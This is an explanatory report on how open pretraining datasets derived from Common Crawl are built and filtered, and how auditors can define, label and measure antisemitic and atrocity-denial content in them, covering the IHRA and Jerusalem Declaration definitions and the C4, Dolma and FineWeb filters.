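# Auditing open pretraining datasets for antisemitic and atrocity-denial content

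## Open training datasets and what an audit can see

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers give the model an enormous body of writing, the pretraining dataset, and have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each prediction to make the token that really came next more likely. A later stage, fine-tuning, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, points out that the pretraining dataset is too large for people to label or check by hand. Developers therefore depend on automatic collection and sorting.

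Much of that writing comes from the web, which includes antisemitic pages and pages that deny or play down the Holocaust and other atrocities. Some pretraining datasets are public, so people who had no part in building them can audit them by inspecting their contents. The figures in published audits differ about a hundredfold, and most of the audits count something broader than antisemitism or denial, such as hate speech in general. How web pages end up in a dataset helps explain why.

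### From a web page to a record

Most open pretraining datasets start with data from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what the servers send back, produces a snapshot roughly once a month. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl.

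Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, uses a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée as the sample record in *FineWeb*, the documentation for its dataset of the same name. The recipe page comes from the October 2021 snapshot, and its route into the dataset is easy to retrace because *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes every step.

The crawler saved the page's HTML on the evening of 15 October 2021. Common Crawl rarely stores images or PDFs, so a text audit will miss most scanned pamphlets and memes. Common Crawl also cuts off long pages, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since.

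**Text extraction.** FineWeb's builders first removed addresses that were on a blocklist of adult sites. They then used a tool called trafilatura to extract the main text from the HTML, leaving out menus and other clutter. For the recipe, this left 53 words describing the dessert, with no ingredient list or method. An auditor of FineWeb sees only those 53 words, not the rest of the page.

**Language selection.** A small classifier scored the text 0.949 for English. FineWeb keeps anything from 0.65 upwards.

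Filtering rules discard pages that look like junk based on the shape of their text, such as how often lines repeat or end in punctuation. After the first round of filtering, about 36 trillion tokens remained from 96 snapshots.

**Deduplication.** The web contains many copies of the same text, so FineWeb uses MinHash to remove near-duplicates. MinHash breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if they agree on all eight fingerprints in any group, and FineWeb keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates. If two documents share a fraction *s* of their five-word runs, the chance that they match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for *s* = 0.75 and about 5% for *s* = 0.5.

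Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all the snapshots together, which left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them hardly improved. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens and worked better, so they released FineWeb that way. Within a snapshot, deduplication may reduce ten near-identical copies of a denialist tract on ten sites to one document, but the same page can reappear in dozens of snapshots and be counted each time.

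Further rules reduced the total to 15 trillion tokens. The builders masked email and IP addresses before publishing the dataset. Each record contains the page's text, web address, snapshot, crawl date, language score and token count, which is 69 for the recipe.

### What Common Crawl collects

Common Crawl deliberately makes no judgement about content in any step before the blocklist. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. The director said hate speech stays in the archive because somebody may need it, such as a researcher measuring how much of it a country's web contains: "you want that material in there." Common Crawl leaves sorting the content to whoever uses the data. It had earlier made the same argument for keeping spam, since people who build spam filters need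 examples. Spam is still the only content that staff act against, because large networks of interlinked junk pages can trap the crawler and swamp a snapshot.

The policy suits auditors, the users the director had in mind. It also leaves the removal of hateful text entirely to the people who build datasets from the archive. Site owners can block the crawler with a robots.txt file, and publishers can send Common Crawl legal opt-out requests, but these tools let owners exclude their own content regardless of whether it is hateful.

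Pages get into the archive mainly through links. Since 2017 Common Crawl has ranked domains (registered site names, such as example.org) by harmonic centrality. A domain's score rises with every other domain that links to it, directly or through a chain of links. In the standard definition, each adds one divided by the number of links in the shortest chain, so a direct link adds 1 and a two-link chain adds ½. Domains with higher scores are more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of their pages. The score doesn't depend on why one site links to another, so a notorious extremist site that newspapers and watchdogs link to could rank well above an obscure blog with the same opinions.

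Common Crawl's archive is not a representative sample of the web, and its own staff stress that it is not the whole web either. Link ranking makes the crawler less likely to collect pages from communities that few others link to. The New York Times and Facebook, among others, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. The crawler runs from the United States, so multilingual sites tend to serve it their English versions. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost 100 snapshots, and about 40% of the documents met FineWeb's threshold for English, so Baack's description of most of the content as English may be too strong.

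There is no good answer to how much of the web Common Crawl covers. When Allison (2025) asked on its mailing list, in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry S. Thompson replied that the share was 0%, "to quite a few decimal places", because the open web no longer has a definite size. The question makes more sense for a bounded part of the web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) treats repeated crawls as draws from an urn. It assumes that each crawl catches a fraction *c* of the reachable addresses and that a fraction *α* of addresses survives from one year to the next. The share of one crawl's addresses that reappears *t* years later should then be *c·αᵗ*. Fitting this formula to 15 crawls of German university sites gave *c* ≈ 0.46 and *α* ≈ 0.73. The 46% estimate applies to that university archive, not to Common Crawl.

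Common Crawl (2026) reported in July that its engineers had since applied a version of the model to their own data. The simple urn did not fit, so they had to assume a persistent core of domains, plus others that appear in some snapshots and not in others. Sites that do appear are usually incomplete, since Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the holdings as a subset of each site's pages. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that never change. An old denialist essay could be missing from this year's snapshots but appear in several earlier ones, so an audit of a single snapshot cannot establish that a page or a site is absent from the archive.

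### The datasets made from it

Four derived datasets matter most here. The token counts for the first two, and FineWeb's original count, come from Penedo and colleagues' 2024 paper.

| Dataset | Maker | Date | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | 2019 | 172 billion tokens, from one snapshot (April 2019) | English |
| Dolma | Allen Institute for AI | paper 2024 | Common Crawl part: 3 trillion tokens in version 1.6, 1.2 trillion in version 1.7 | English |
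| FineWeb | Hugging Face | April 2024 | 15 trillion tokens at release, 18.5 trillion since July 2025 | English |
| FineWeb-2 | Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL | paper June 2025 | 5 billion documents, 20 terabytes | more than 1,000 |

A figure for Dolma or FineWeb means little without a version number, because the contents change. Dolma's web portion shrank by more than half between two versions, and Hugging Face deleted certain domains from FineWeb in January 2025 after a legal demand. FineWeb-2 starts from the roughly 60% of extracted text that FineWeb excluded because of its language. A deduplicated but unfiltered version of FineWeb-2 is also public, so an auditor can check what the filters removed.

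Newer datasets reuse text from these. FineWeb-Edu consists of 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and the records of *Ultra FineWeb* list FineWeb as their source. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), lists other large collections that contain Common Crawl text, including RedPajama and the 7-trillion-token Nemotron-CC. The Allen Institute trains its open Olmo models on Dolma, and Meta included C4 in the training data for the first LLaMA. According to the Mozilla research cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

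OpenAI gave no account of the pretraining data for GPT-4, and neither did Meta for Llama 2. An outsider cannot search a private dataset and can at best query the finished model, which gives much less direct evidence. Audits of open datasets still have some bearing on the closed ones. Ziems and colleagues write that most developers include a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, and Baack reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. But several leading companies now run their own crawlers, and their filters are mostly secret. If an audit finds a website in C4, a closed developer's crawler probably came across the same site, but the audit cannot show whether its pages survived that developer's filtering, or how many did.

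### Units and errors

A document is one record in a dataset, usually the text of one web page. The recipe is one document of 69 tokens by the tokenizer of the older model GPT-2; a different tokenizer would split the words differently and give another count. Domains are a coarser unit. The August 2026 snapshot had 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), or about 65 pages per domain on average. Common Crawl counts each capture as a page, so duplicates make the total higher than the number of distinct addresses.

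Prevalence is the share of a dataset that belongs to a category, and it can be measured by document or by token. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 documents and 5 million tokens, 20 documents deny an atrocity. Prevalence by document is 0.2%. If those 20 documents are long essays of 2,000 tokens each, they contain 40,000 tokens, and prevalence by token is 0.8%, four times as high.

Suppose an auditor runs a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, on the same dataset. It flags 50 documents, of which 15 are denial. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are correctly flagged, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of true cases that the program finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Reporting the flagged share as the amount of denial would give 0.5%, two and a half times the true figure, even though the program missed a quarter of the real cases. An auditor who knows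 the precision and recall can correct for this, but false alarms normally far outnumber misses when the content is rare.

Auditors look for such documents in three ways. Domain lookup counts the pages or tokens from each site on a list of known websites. It is quick when every record includes its web address, but it misses hateful text on unlisted sites and counts harmless pages on listed ones. Keyword search looks for chosen words or phrases in the full text, so it finds a museum's rebuttal of a denialist slogan as well as the page that spreads it. Random sampling has people or a classifier judge each document in a random sample, then scales the result up to the whole dataset. It can catch hateful text on unlisted sites and in unexpected wording, but at a prevalence of 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 documents would contain about two cases.

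## Deciding what counts as antisemitism or denial

People and classifiers need criteria for judging a sample of documents. Suppose two auditors read a page that politely argues that about one million Jews died under the Nazis, not six million. One auditor counts only open hatred and leaves the page out. The other counts it as Holocaust denial. Neither has misread the page, and better software won't make their totals agree, because they are using different criteria.

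Before counting anything, an audit needs a written rule that defines the category. The rule also has to settle how to label a page that repeats a hateful claim in order to attack it, and whether one sentence is enough to label a long document. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* that many researchers have written their own ad hoc definitions of antisemitism. Those who borrow a definition mostly take it from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body.

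### The IHRA definitions

IHRA's *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016) describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". That sentence is too vague to sort web pages by, so auditors would have to rely mainly on the 11 examples attached to it. They include calls to kill or harm Jews, the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy, and blaming Jews as a people for what one Jew did. Examples 4 and 5 cover denying the fact, scope, mechanisms or intent of the Holocaust, and accusing Jews or Israel of inventing or exaggerating it. Several others concern Israel. Under the definition, the examples "could" be antisemitic depending on context, so a page that matches one is not automatically antisemitic. More than 40 countries have adopted or endorsed the definition, including, according to the European Commission, all 27 EU members.

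A separate text, IHRA's *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion*, dates from 2013. Denial here means claiming that the Holocaust did not take place. It may also include casting doubt on the gas chambers or mass shootings, or on the Nazis' intent to destroy the Jewish people. Distortion takes five forms:

- excusing the Holocaust or minimising its impact, including the part played by Germany's collaborators
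- grossly minimising the number of victims
- blaming Jews for their own genocide
- presenting the Holocaust as a good thing
- shifting the blame for the Nazi camps onto other nations

The IHRA definition does not clearly separate denial from distortion on the point where the two auditors disagreed. It lists gross minimisation of the death toll as distortion, but its opening sentence also describes denial as rejecting the "extent" of the extermination. When IHRA adopted the definition, the Israeli delegate Gideon Behar told The Jerusalem Post that putting the toll at two million was denial. Auditors need a rule for classifying such claims, and should publish it, unless they report denial and distortion as one figure.

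Under the IHRA texts, all Holocaust denial counts as antisemitism, but some distortion doesn't. While labelling tweets for *Antisemitic Messages?*, Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023) saw a rise in Holocaust distortions during the Covid pandemic. Most of these did not fit the IHRA definition of antisemitism, and the team gave distortion its own label.

### Speech about Israel

*The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021) is the main alternative to the IHRA definition, and a group of scholars in Holocaust history, Jewish studies and Middle East studies wrote it in response. It defines antisemitism as prejudice, discrimination, hostility or violence aimed at "Jews as Jews", or at Jewish institutions because they are Jewish. Of its 15 guidelines, five are general, five describe speech about Israel and Palestine that is antisemitic on the face of it, and five describe speech that is not.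 The two definitions disagree about Israel but hardly differ on denial, since guideline 5 also treats denying or minimising the Holocaust as antisemitic.

| Claim in a document | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, described through the medieval blood libel | Antisemitic (example 9) | Antisemitic (guideline 6) |
| Jews everywhere answer for Israel's actions | Antisemitic (example 11) | Antisemitic (guideline 7) |
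| Israel's existence is a racist endeavour | Antisemitic (example 7) | Not in itself (guidelines 12 and 13) |
| Israel's policy resembles that of the Nazis | Antisemitic (example 10) | No specific guideline; depends on context |
| People should boycott Israel | No specific example; depends on context | Not in itself (guideline 14) |

The Declaration's drafters consider the IHRA text unclear and open to very different readings. In DW's *A new definition for antisemitism?*, Amos Goldberg, one of the drafters, says the problem is less the definition than its examples, seven of which relate to Israel. *A new declaration aims to fight antisemitism without curtailing free speech*, an essay in The Forward, argues that people now invoke the IHRA definition to restrict legitimate debate.

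Defenders of the IHRA text can point to its exemption for criticism of Israel "similar to that leveled against any other country". The American Jewish Committee, which helped draft the original version, argues in *The Working Definition of Antisemitism* that adopting the definition shows that a government understands the threat. NGO Monitor's *The Jerusalem Declaration’s Bogus Definition of Anti-Semitism* accuses activists, especially boycott supporters, of misrepresenting the definition's examples about Israel as an attempt to silence critics.

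The free-speech objection has less force for an audit than on a campus, because labeling a page does not restrict anyone's speech. It regains its force if a developer uses the labels to decide which pages to delete. But an auditor who excludes everything about Israel will miss pages where "Zionists" replaces the "Jews" of older conspiracy texts, and both definitions count those pages as antisemitic.

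The choice of definition can greatly change the total an audit reports. In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), Wiedemann and Wehrend divided the IHRA definition into 26 categories, including calling Israel an apartheid state or a colonial project, supporting a boycott, and accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza. They had a language model label 125,718 German posts about Jews or Israel from the three months before and after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The model marked 1.7% of the Facebook posts and 15.9% of the Telegram posts as antisemitic.

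After the attack, the genocide accusation was the largest category on Facebook. Under the Declaration, making that accusation against the Israeli state would not usually count as antisemitic on its own, so the Facebook figure would fall. How far it would fall depends on how many of those posts also fit another category. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that a growing number of observers think the war has met the criteria for genocide, but they argue that this was probably not yet true in the period they studied. Their label therefore depends partly on a judgement about the war during that period. Anyone applying the same rule to a 2026 web crawl would have to make that judgement again, or risk labelling a human-rights group's legal report as antisemitic.

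Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) avoided the dispute in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*. They took incident reports from the AMCHA Initiative, which tracks antisemitism at universities, and left out entries whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel, such as boycott activity. They expected both definitions to cover the remaining 4,410 incidents. This made the set less contested but narrower. An auditor could keep more information by giving the disputed categories their own label and publishing the total with and without them.

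### From a definition to a label

The IHRA definition was written for governments and police, and it leaves a lot unsaid. It mentions "classic" antisemitism, for example, without listing the stereotypes. In *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content*, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) used the historical literature to list the stereotypes, supposed crimes and recurring phrases that the definition leaves out. They also interpreted some passages more specifically, deciding that accusing Israel of racism was not antisemitic in itself but that calling it an apartheid state as such was.

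They judged each tweet by its message, not its author's intent. For example, a Twitter bot that posted random lines from Shakespeare had no motive, but one of those lines could still convey an antisemitic idea. Linking to antisemitic material without comment or quoting it approvingly counted as spreading it. A tweet did not count if the user showed disagreement, even through sarcasm.

An auditor needs to distinguish text that endorses a hateful or denialist claim from text that reports, teaches about or rebuts one. Neither the IHRA definition nor the Declaration has a specific rule for quotation beyond a general instruction to consider the context, so an auditor has to write one. The Safe, Topical and Toxic scheme, which other researchers developed for web text, has a separate class for text that discusses harmful content without endorsing it.

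Jikeli and colleagues tested their guidelines on two random samples of 400 tweets from 2018, one containing "Israel" and the other containing words that begin with "Jew". Excluding deleted tweets, foreign-language tweets and 128 tweets about jewelry left 247 in the "Israel" sample and 172 in the "Jew" sample. Two trained students labelled each sample. In the "Jew" sample, one marked 31 tweets (18%) as antisemitic or probably antisemitic, and the other marked 21 (12%). In the "Israel" sample, the counts were 31 (12.6%) and 23 (9.3%); the percentages printed in the paper are slightly higher than its counts give.

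The annotators also marked tweets that called out antisemitism. In the "Jew" sample they found 25 and 36 of these, about as many as the antisemitic ones. Even trained readers confused the two. One annotator labelled a tweet antisemitic although it came from MEMRI, an organisation that monitors antisemitism in Middle Eastern media, and was exposing the speech it described.

The 2023 project was larger and stricter. Eight expert annotators labelled tweets from 2019 to 2021, with two annotators per sample. To label a tweet antisemitic, an annotator had to pick the section of the IHRA definition that applied. Annotators could also tick a box if they personally disagreed with the result, which was meant to keep their own definitions out of the labels.

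The annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.66 before they discussed their differences. Kappa corrects for chance agreement: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If both annotators call 18% of tweets antisemitic, chance alone gives about 70% agreement, and a kappa of 0.66 corresponds to about 90%. The correction matters even more for rare content, such as a dataset where 0.2% of documents deny an atrocity, because two annotators who never flag anything will agree every time.

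Jikeli and colleagues dropped the few tweets that annotators still disagreed on after discussion. Of the remaining 6,941 tweets, 1,250 (18%) were antisemitic. This figure doesn't measure the prevalence of antisemitism on Twitter, or even in tweets about Jews, because the set includes tweets found by searching for two slurs. Among tweets found with the plain word "Jews", 483 of 4,605 (10.5%) were antisemitic. Only 34% of the tweets containing one of the slurs, an old insult for Jews, were antisemitic, and in many of the others the user was objecting to the word. Dropping the unresolved tweets also makes the set easier to label than the material an auditor will meet.

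Denial seems harder to label consistently than the arguments over Israel suggest. Wiedemann and Wehrend had a second person relabel half of their 803 test posts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.51 for Holocaust denial and 0.68 for distortion, against 0.82 for the genocide accusation and 0.92 for comparisons with the Nazis. The denial and distortion figures are rough because they rest on very few posts (13 and 19 in the full test set). Annotators can also easily agree that a post accuses Israel of genocide but disagree about whether the accusation is antisemitic, which kappa doesn't measure here.

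### Other atrocities

The IHRA texts cover only Holocaust denial. CyberWell, a nonprofit that tracks antisemitism on social media, notes this gap in *Denial and Conspiratorial Self Victimization in Antisemitic Discourse* and added its own categories for claims that the 7 October attack and later attacks on Jews were faked or staged by the victims. Some platforms have a more general rule. YouTube, for instance, bans content denying that "a well-documented, violent event took place". This wording could cover any atrocity, but someone still has to decide which events are well documented, and governments disagree on that.

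Turkey's government accepts that many Armenians died in the deportations that began in 1915 but rejects the word "genocide", which the United States, Germany and France use. Two international courts have ruled that the killing of about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide, but leading politicians in Serbia and in Bosnia's Serb entity still dispute this. A rule that counts any rejection of the word "genocide" as denial will therefore flag official statements and a good deal of ordinary news coverage. It makes more sense to separate denial (the claim that the killings did not happen), distortion (the claim that they were smaller or more excusable than the evidence shows), and the claim that a particular legal term does not fit. The third could have its own label, so that readers can include or exclude it.

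Disputed death tolls also make denial harder to define. China's official death toll for the Nanjing massacre of 1937–38 is 300,000, the postwar Tokyo tribunal put it above 200,000, and Japan's government accepts that its troops killed civilians but says the number is hard to establish. The auditor therefore has to choose a baseline for judging "gross minimisation". On Rwanda, the UN tribunal treated the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi as a fact of common knowledge. Presenting it as one of two equal genocides is a common distortion, but Tutsi-led forces did kill Hutu civilians, and a page that documents those killings is not denial.

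Russia's government has claimed that the 2022 killing of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged, although UN human rights investigators documented it. Russian state news sites carry that claim, but they also publish weather reports and football results, so counting every page on these sites as denial would include mostly harmless pages. Lists of denial sites are also scarcer for atrocities like this one than for the Holocaust.

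Court records add a large amount of text that discusses atrocities and their denial. The Yugoslavia tribunal alone has put about 2.5 million pages of transcripts online, according to *A New Dataset for Topic-Based Paragraph Classification in Genocide-Related Court Transcripts* (2022). A defendant's denial in such a transcript is part of the trial record. The paper's dataset has labels for paragraphs rather than whole transcripts, and the choice of unit matters just as much for web pages.

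### Five documents

The following five invented documents all contain the claim that the gas chambers never existed: a polite, footnoted essay that argues for it, a museum page that rebuts it, a court report that quotes a man on trial for saying it, a long forum thread in which one commenter asserts it, and a page from an archive of leaked extremist chats.

| Document | Contains the claim | Endorses it as a whole | Has a passage that endorses it |
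|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-scholarly essay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Museum rebuttal | Yes | No | No |
| Court report | Yes | No | No |
| Forum thread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaked chats | Yes | Depends on the framing | Yes |

The count is five if it includes every document that contains the claim, three if it includes only passages that endorse the claim, and one or two if it includes only documents that, taken as a whole, endorse it.

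The essay is denial under the IHRA text of 2013 and antisemitic under both IHRA's 2016 definition and the Declaration, even if its tone is courteous. It would be harder to label if it were written only as questions about the gas chambers. The 2013 text would still apply, because it includes "calling into doubt" how the Nazis killed, but the Declaration refers to people "claiming" that there were no gas chambers, which fits questions less well. A rule for hate speech may miss both versions. CyberWell's *The State of Online Antisemitism 2025* (2026) reports, for example, that X allowed posts that cast doubt on established facts about the Holocaust as long as they did not explicitly target Jews.

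The museum page and the court report should pass under all three definitions, provided the annotator can see enough of them. If the museum page is split into single sentences, the one that states the myth looks like denial. Knowing the source also helps. Wiedemann and Wehrend gave their models the name of each post's author, reasoning that a Jewish newspaper describing an antisemitic incident is very unlikely to approve of it. Datasets such as FineWeb keep each page's web address, which an auditor can use in the same way.

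The forum thread shows why a label for the whole document is not enough. The comment meets all three definitions, but none of them includes a rule for labelling the thread that contains it. On Twitter, the comment would be its own tweet, and Jikeli's annotators would label it using the surrounding thread as context. A web crawl stores the entire thread as one document. If the thread is 4,000 tokens long and the comment is 80, labelling the document as denial overstates the amount of denial fiftyfold, and labelling it as harmless misses the comment.

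The leaked chats are the hardest case because the people who wrote them meant what they said, while the people who published them may have wanted to expose the group. Under Jikeli's rules, a page would count as discussing the content if the publisher clearly stated disapproval, and as spreading it if the page contained only the chat logs. But text extraction often strips a page's banner and menus, so a statement that visitors to the site can see may be missing from the dataset. Auditors studying what a model is trained on should label the text that remains, while those studying who publishes hatred should check the original site. The choice between IHRA and the Declaration also matters, since extremist chats may include remarks about Israel that are antisemitic under only one of them.

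The most useful record for measuring prevalence would label each document's overall stance and mark each passage that endorses antisemitism or denial, along with the passage's length in tokens. Annotators need the surrounding paragraphs to judge a passage. Recording both the stance and the passages takes more work, but it lets readers recalculate the total under a different rule.

### Denial as a share of antisemitism

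Even when the rule for what counts is settled, a figure for antisemitism is a poor guide to the amount of denial, which is a small part of it. CyberWell's *Holocaust Denial and Distortion on Social Media Yom HaShoah 2023* (2023) reports that denial and distortion made up 4.1% of the antisemitic posts the group collected in 2022. CyberWell finds posts on Facebook, Instagram, X (then Twitter), TikTok and YouTube by keyword, in English and Arabic, and its analysts check them against the IHRA definition. The 4.1% covers IHRA examples 4 and 5 together, so denial in the strict sense presumably made up less.

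The share reached 11% in 2024, when CyberWell's *Online Antisemitism 2024* counted 326 such posts, and fell below 8% in 2025, though posts that fit both examples count twice in these later figures. Against Holocaust Distortion's *What can we do to counter Holocaust denial and distortion?* reports that a study by the United Nations and UNESCO found more than 16%, but that percentage can't be compared with the others. It is a share of posts about the Holocaust, so the total includes posts by museums and teachers and leaves out antisemitism on other subjects.

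All of these figures describe social media, so there is no reason to assume that the 4.1% share holds in a pretraining dataset. If an audit found that 0.1% of a dataset's documents were antisemitic, multiplying by 4.1% would give an unsupported estimate of 41 denialist documents per million. CyberWell suggests that its 2022 share was low because platforms automatically catch denial more often than other antisemitism. A denialist's own website has no such moderation, so denial could well make up a larger part of the antisemitic text on the open web.

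## What filters remove before an audit begins

A denialist website has no moderators, but its pages still have to pass a dataset's filters before a model can be trained on them. An auditor of the finished dataset sees only the pages that passed. If the audit finds little antisemitism, the auditor can't tell from that dataset alone whether the crawler collected little or the filters removed most of it.

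Three invented pages make the filters easier to compare. The first is a rant against Jews, written in ordinary paragraphs and full of slurs. The second is a courteous, footnoted essay that denies the gas chambers existed and contains no slurs or obscenities. The third is a museum's history of a concentration camp, which mentions the swastika on the guards' flag and prisoners standing nude in the snow. The outcomes below are deductions from each dataset's published rules, not test results.

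### C4's word list

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4, lists the dataset's cleaning rules. Google's engineers kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. They also removed every page that contained any entry from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words".

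The list has more than 400 entries, according to Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023). It mixes sexual terms with slurs and includes "swastika" and "nude". Engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock first wrote it to keep such words out of search suggestions. The rule applies regardless of how a page uses a word.

C4's filter therefore removes the rant, provided that at least one of its slurs is on the list. It also removes the camp history, because the word "swastika" alone is enough. The denial essay stays, though an equally polite one that mentioned swastikas or nude prisoners would be removed.

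Length matters as much as subject. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is a listed word, scattered at random. A page of *n* words then escapes with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which is 96% for 400 words and 61% for 5,000. Real removals fit the pattern. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list:

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
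| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the rest. These counts use a different tokenizer from the one behind the usual figure of 172 billion tokens. Detailed histories and court reports tend to be long, as do forum threads and pseudo-scholarly essays.

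Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 removed documents and used a program to group them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics.

They then searched for 22 patterns that mention a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and computed the pointwise mutual information between each mention and removal, which is the logarithm of *p*(mention and removal) / (*p*(mention) × *p*(removal)). It is above zero when pages with the mention are removed more often than expected by chance. Mentions of sexual orientation scored highest. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

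Removal rates also varied widely by dialect. A model trained on 60 million tweets assigned each document to its most likely variety of English. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The groups were very unequal in size, and the model classified 97.8% of the surviving documents as White-aligned English. Because the model was trained on tweets, it may misclassify longer web pages, but probably not often enough to explain such a wide gap.

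In the text left after filtering, 73.2% of the sentiment-carrying words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The figure for "Jewish" covers 3.4 million words, so a few thousand denial essays would barely change it, especially if their tone was polite.

Orr notes that The Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although a strict reading of the rule would leave none. The newspaper may have counted plurals or compounds that the filter didn't match, or used a copy built without the list. Either way, an auditor should check that the camp history is missing before blaming the filter.

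### "The best bad option"

In July 2022, Orr asked one of C4's creators about the list, which looks like a careless choice for a dataset that went on to train many models. The creator said that nine engineers were building T5, the language model for which Google made C4, and that none of them was "the dataset person". They didn't have the time or staff to curate web pages by hand, and they did not want to impose their own views of good web content.

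Google's lawyers ruled out using the company's own crawl, so the team used Common Crawl. Google also would not have let the engineers publish their own exclusion list, so they used a public one, which made someone else responsible for its contents. The creator called the public list "the best bad option", described the filtering as "bone-headed", and said the loss of text by and about minorities was "somewhat expected but not intended".

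This is one person's recollection, about three years after the event, but it does explain why nobody adapted a list made for photo searches to a dataset that would include history and medicine. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that the builders of mC4, the multilingual successor, kept the bad-word list but dropped the rule about final punctuation because it doesn't work in every language.

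### Dolma's toxicity classifiers

The Allen Institute for AI did not apply the word list to the pages it took from Common Crawl. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe two small classifiers that they trained instead with fastText, a tool that scores text by the words and short word sequences in it. (Dolma also includes a copy of C4, which had already lost pages to the list.)

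The training data came from Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a set of forum comments with up to six labels: toxic, severe toxic, threat, insult, obscene and identity hate. For the "hate" classifier, the positive examples were all labelled comments except those marked only as obscene. An insult to a single forum user is therefore a positive example, just as a slur against Jews is. The second classifier was trained to detect comments labelled obscene.

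Both classifiers score one sentence at a time, from 0 to 1. If a sentence scores above 0.4, the filter deletes it and leaves the rest of the page. Soldaini and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.0004, which removed 29.1–34.9% of the text. Models trained on what was left generally did better on benchmarks, but the other filters had already removed so much that the researchers chose 0.4 to keep the dataset large. It is unclear how much the 0.4 threshold removed, because the paper's main text gives 5.5–7.3% and its datasheet gives 1.01%.

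Dolma removes the rant's most abusive sentences and keeps the rest, so an auditor would find a milder page than the one the crawler saved. The essay should survive whole because nothing in it resembles a forum insult or threat. The camp history also survives, but it may lose sentences that quote Nazi propaganda. If the museum quotes a slogan and then rebuts it, the dataset could keep only the rebuttal.

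Because Dolma's filter deletes individual sentences, a long forum thread with one abusive denialist comment would stay in the dataset without that comment. C4's filter would remove the whole thread if the comment contained a single word on its blocklist.

Soldaini and colleagues tested the classifier for bias between varieties of English by comparing Reddit comments from forums devoted to particular places. The flagged share differed by less than five percentage points between any two. They acknowledge that location is a crude stand-in for dialect, and the test did not measure bias related to religion. They also excluded 26,123 forums from Dolma's Reddit section because they were adult or banned by Reddit, which presumably removed some openly antisemitic communities.

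The paper describes version 1.6. Soldaini and colleagues planned stricter thresholds for later versions, so an auditor of version 1.7 or newer should check which threshold applied.

### FineWeb's address list and quality rules

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face used a Toulouse university's blocklist of adult sites, but no bad-word list or toxicity classifier. A denialist site is not an adult site, so the blocklist removes its pages only if someone has listed the site by mistake.

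FineWeb borrows rules from C4, but the C4 rules that Penedo and colleagues list and test don't include the bad-word list. They concern short lines, code, placeholder text and legal notices. *GneissWeb* (2025), the paper for a dataset built from FineWeb, summarises the borrowed rules as all of C4's heuristic quality filters except the rule about final punctuation. That summary is easy to misread as including the bad-word list.

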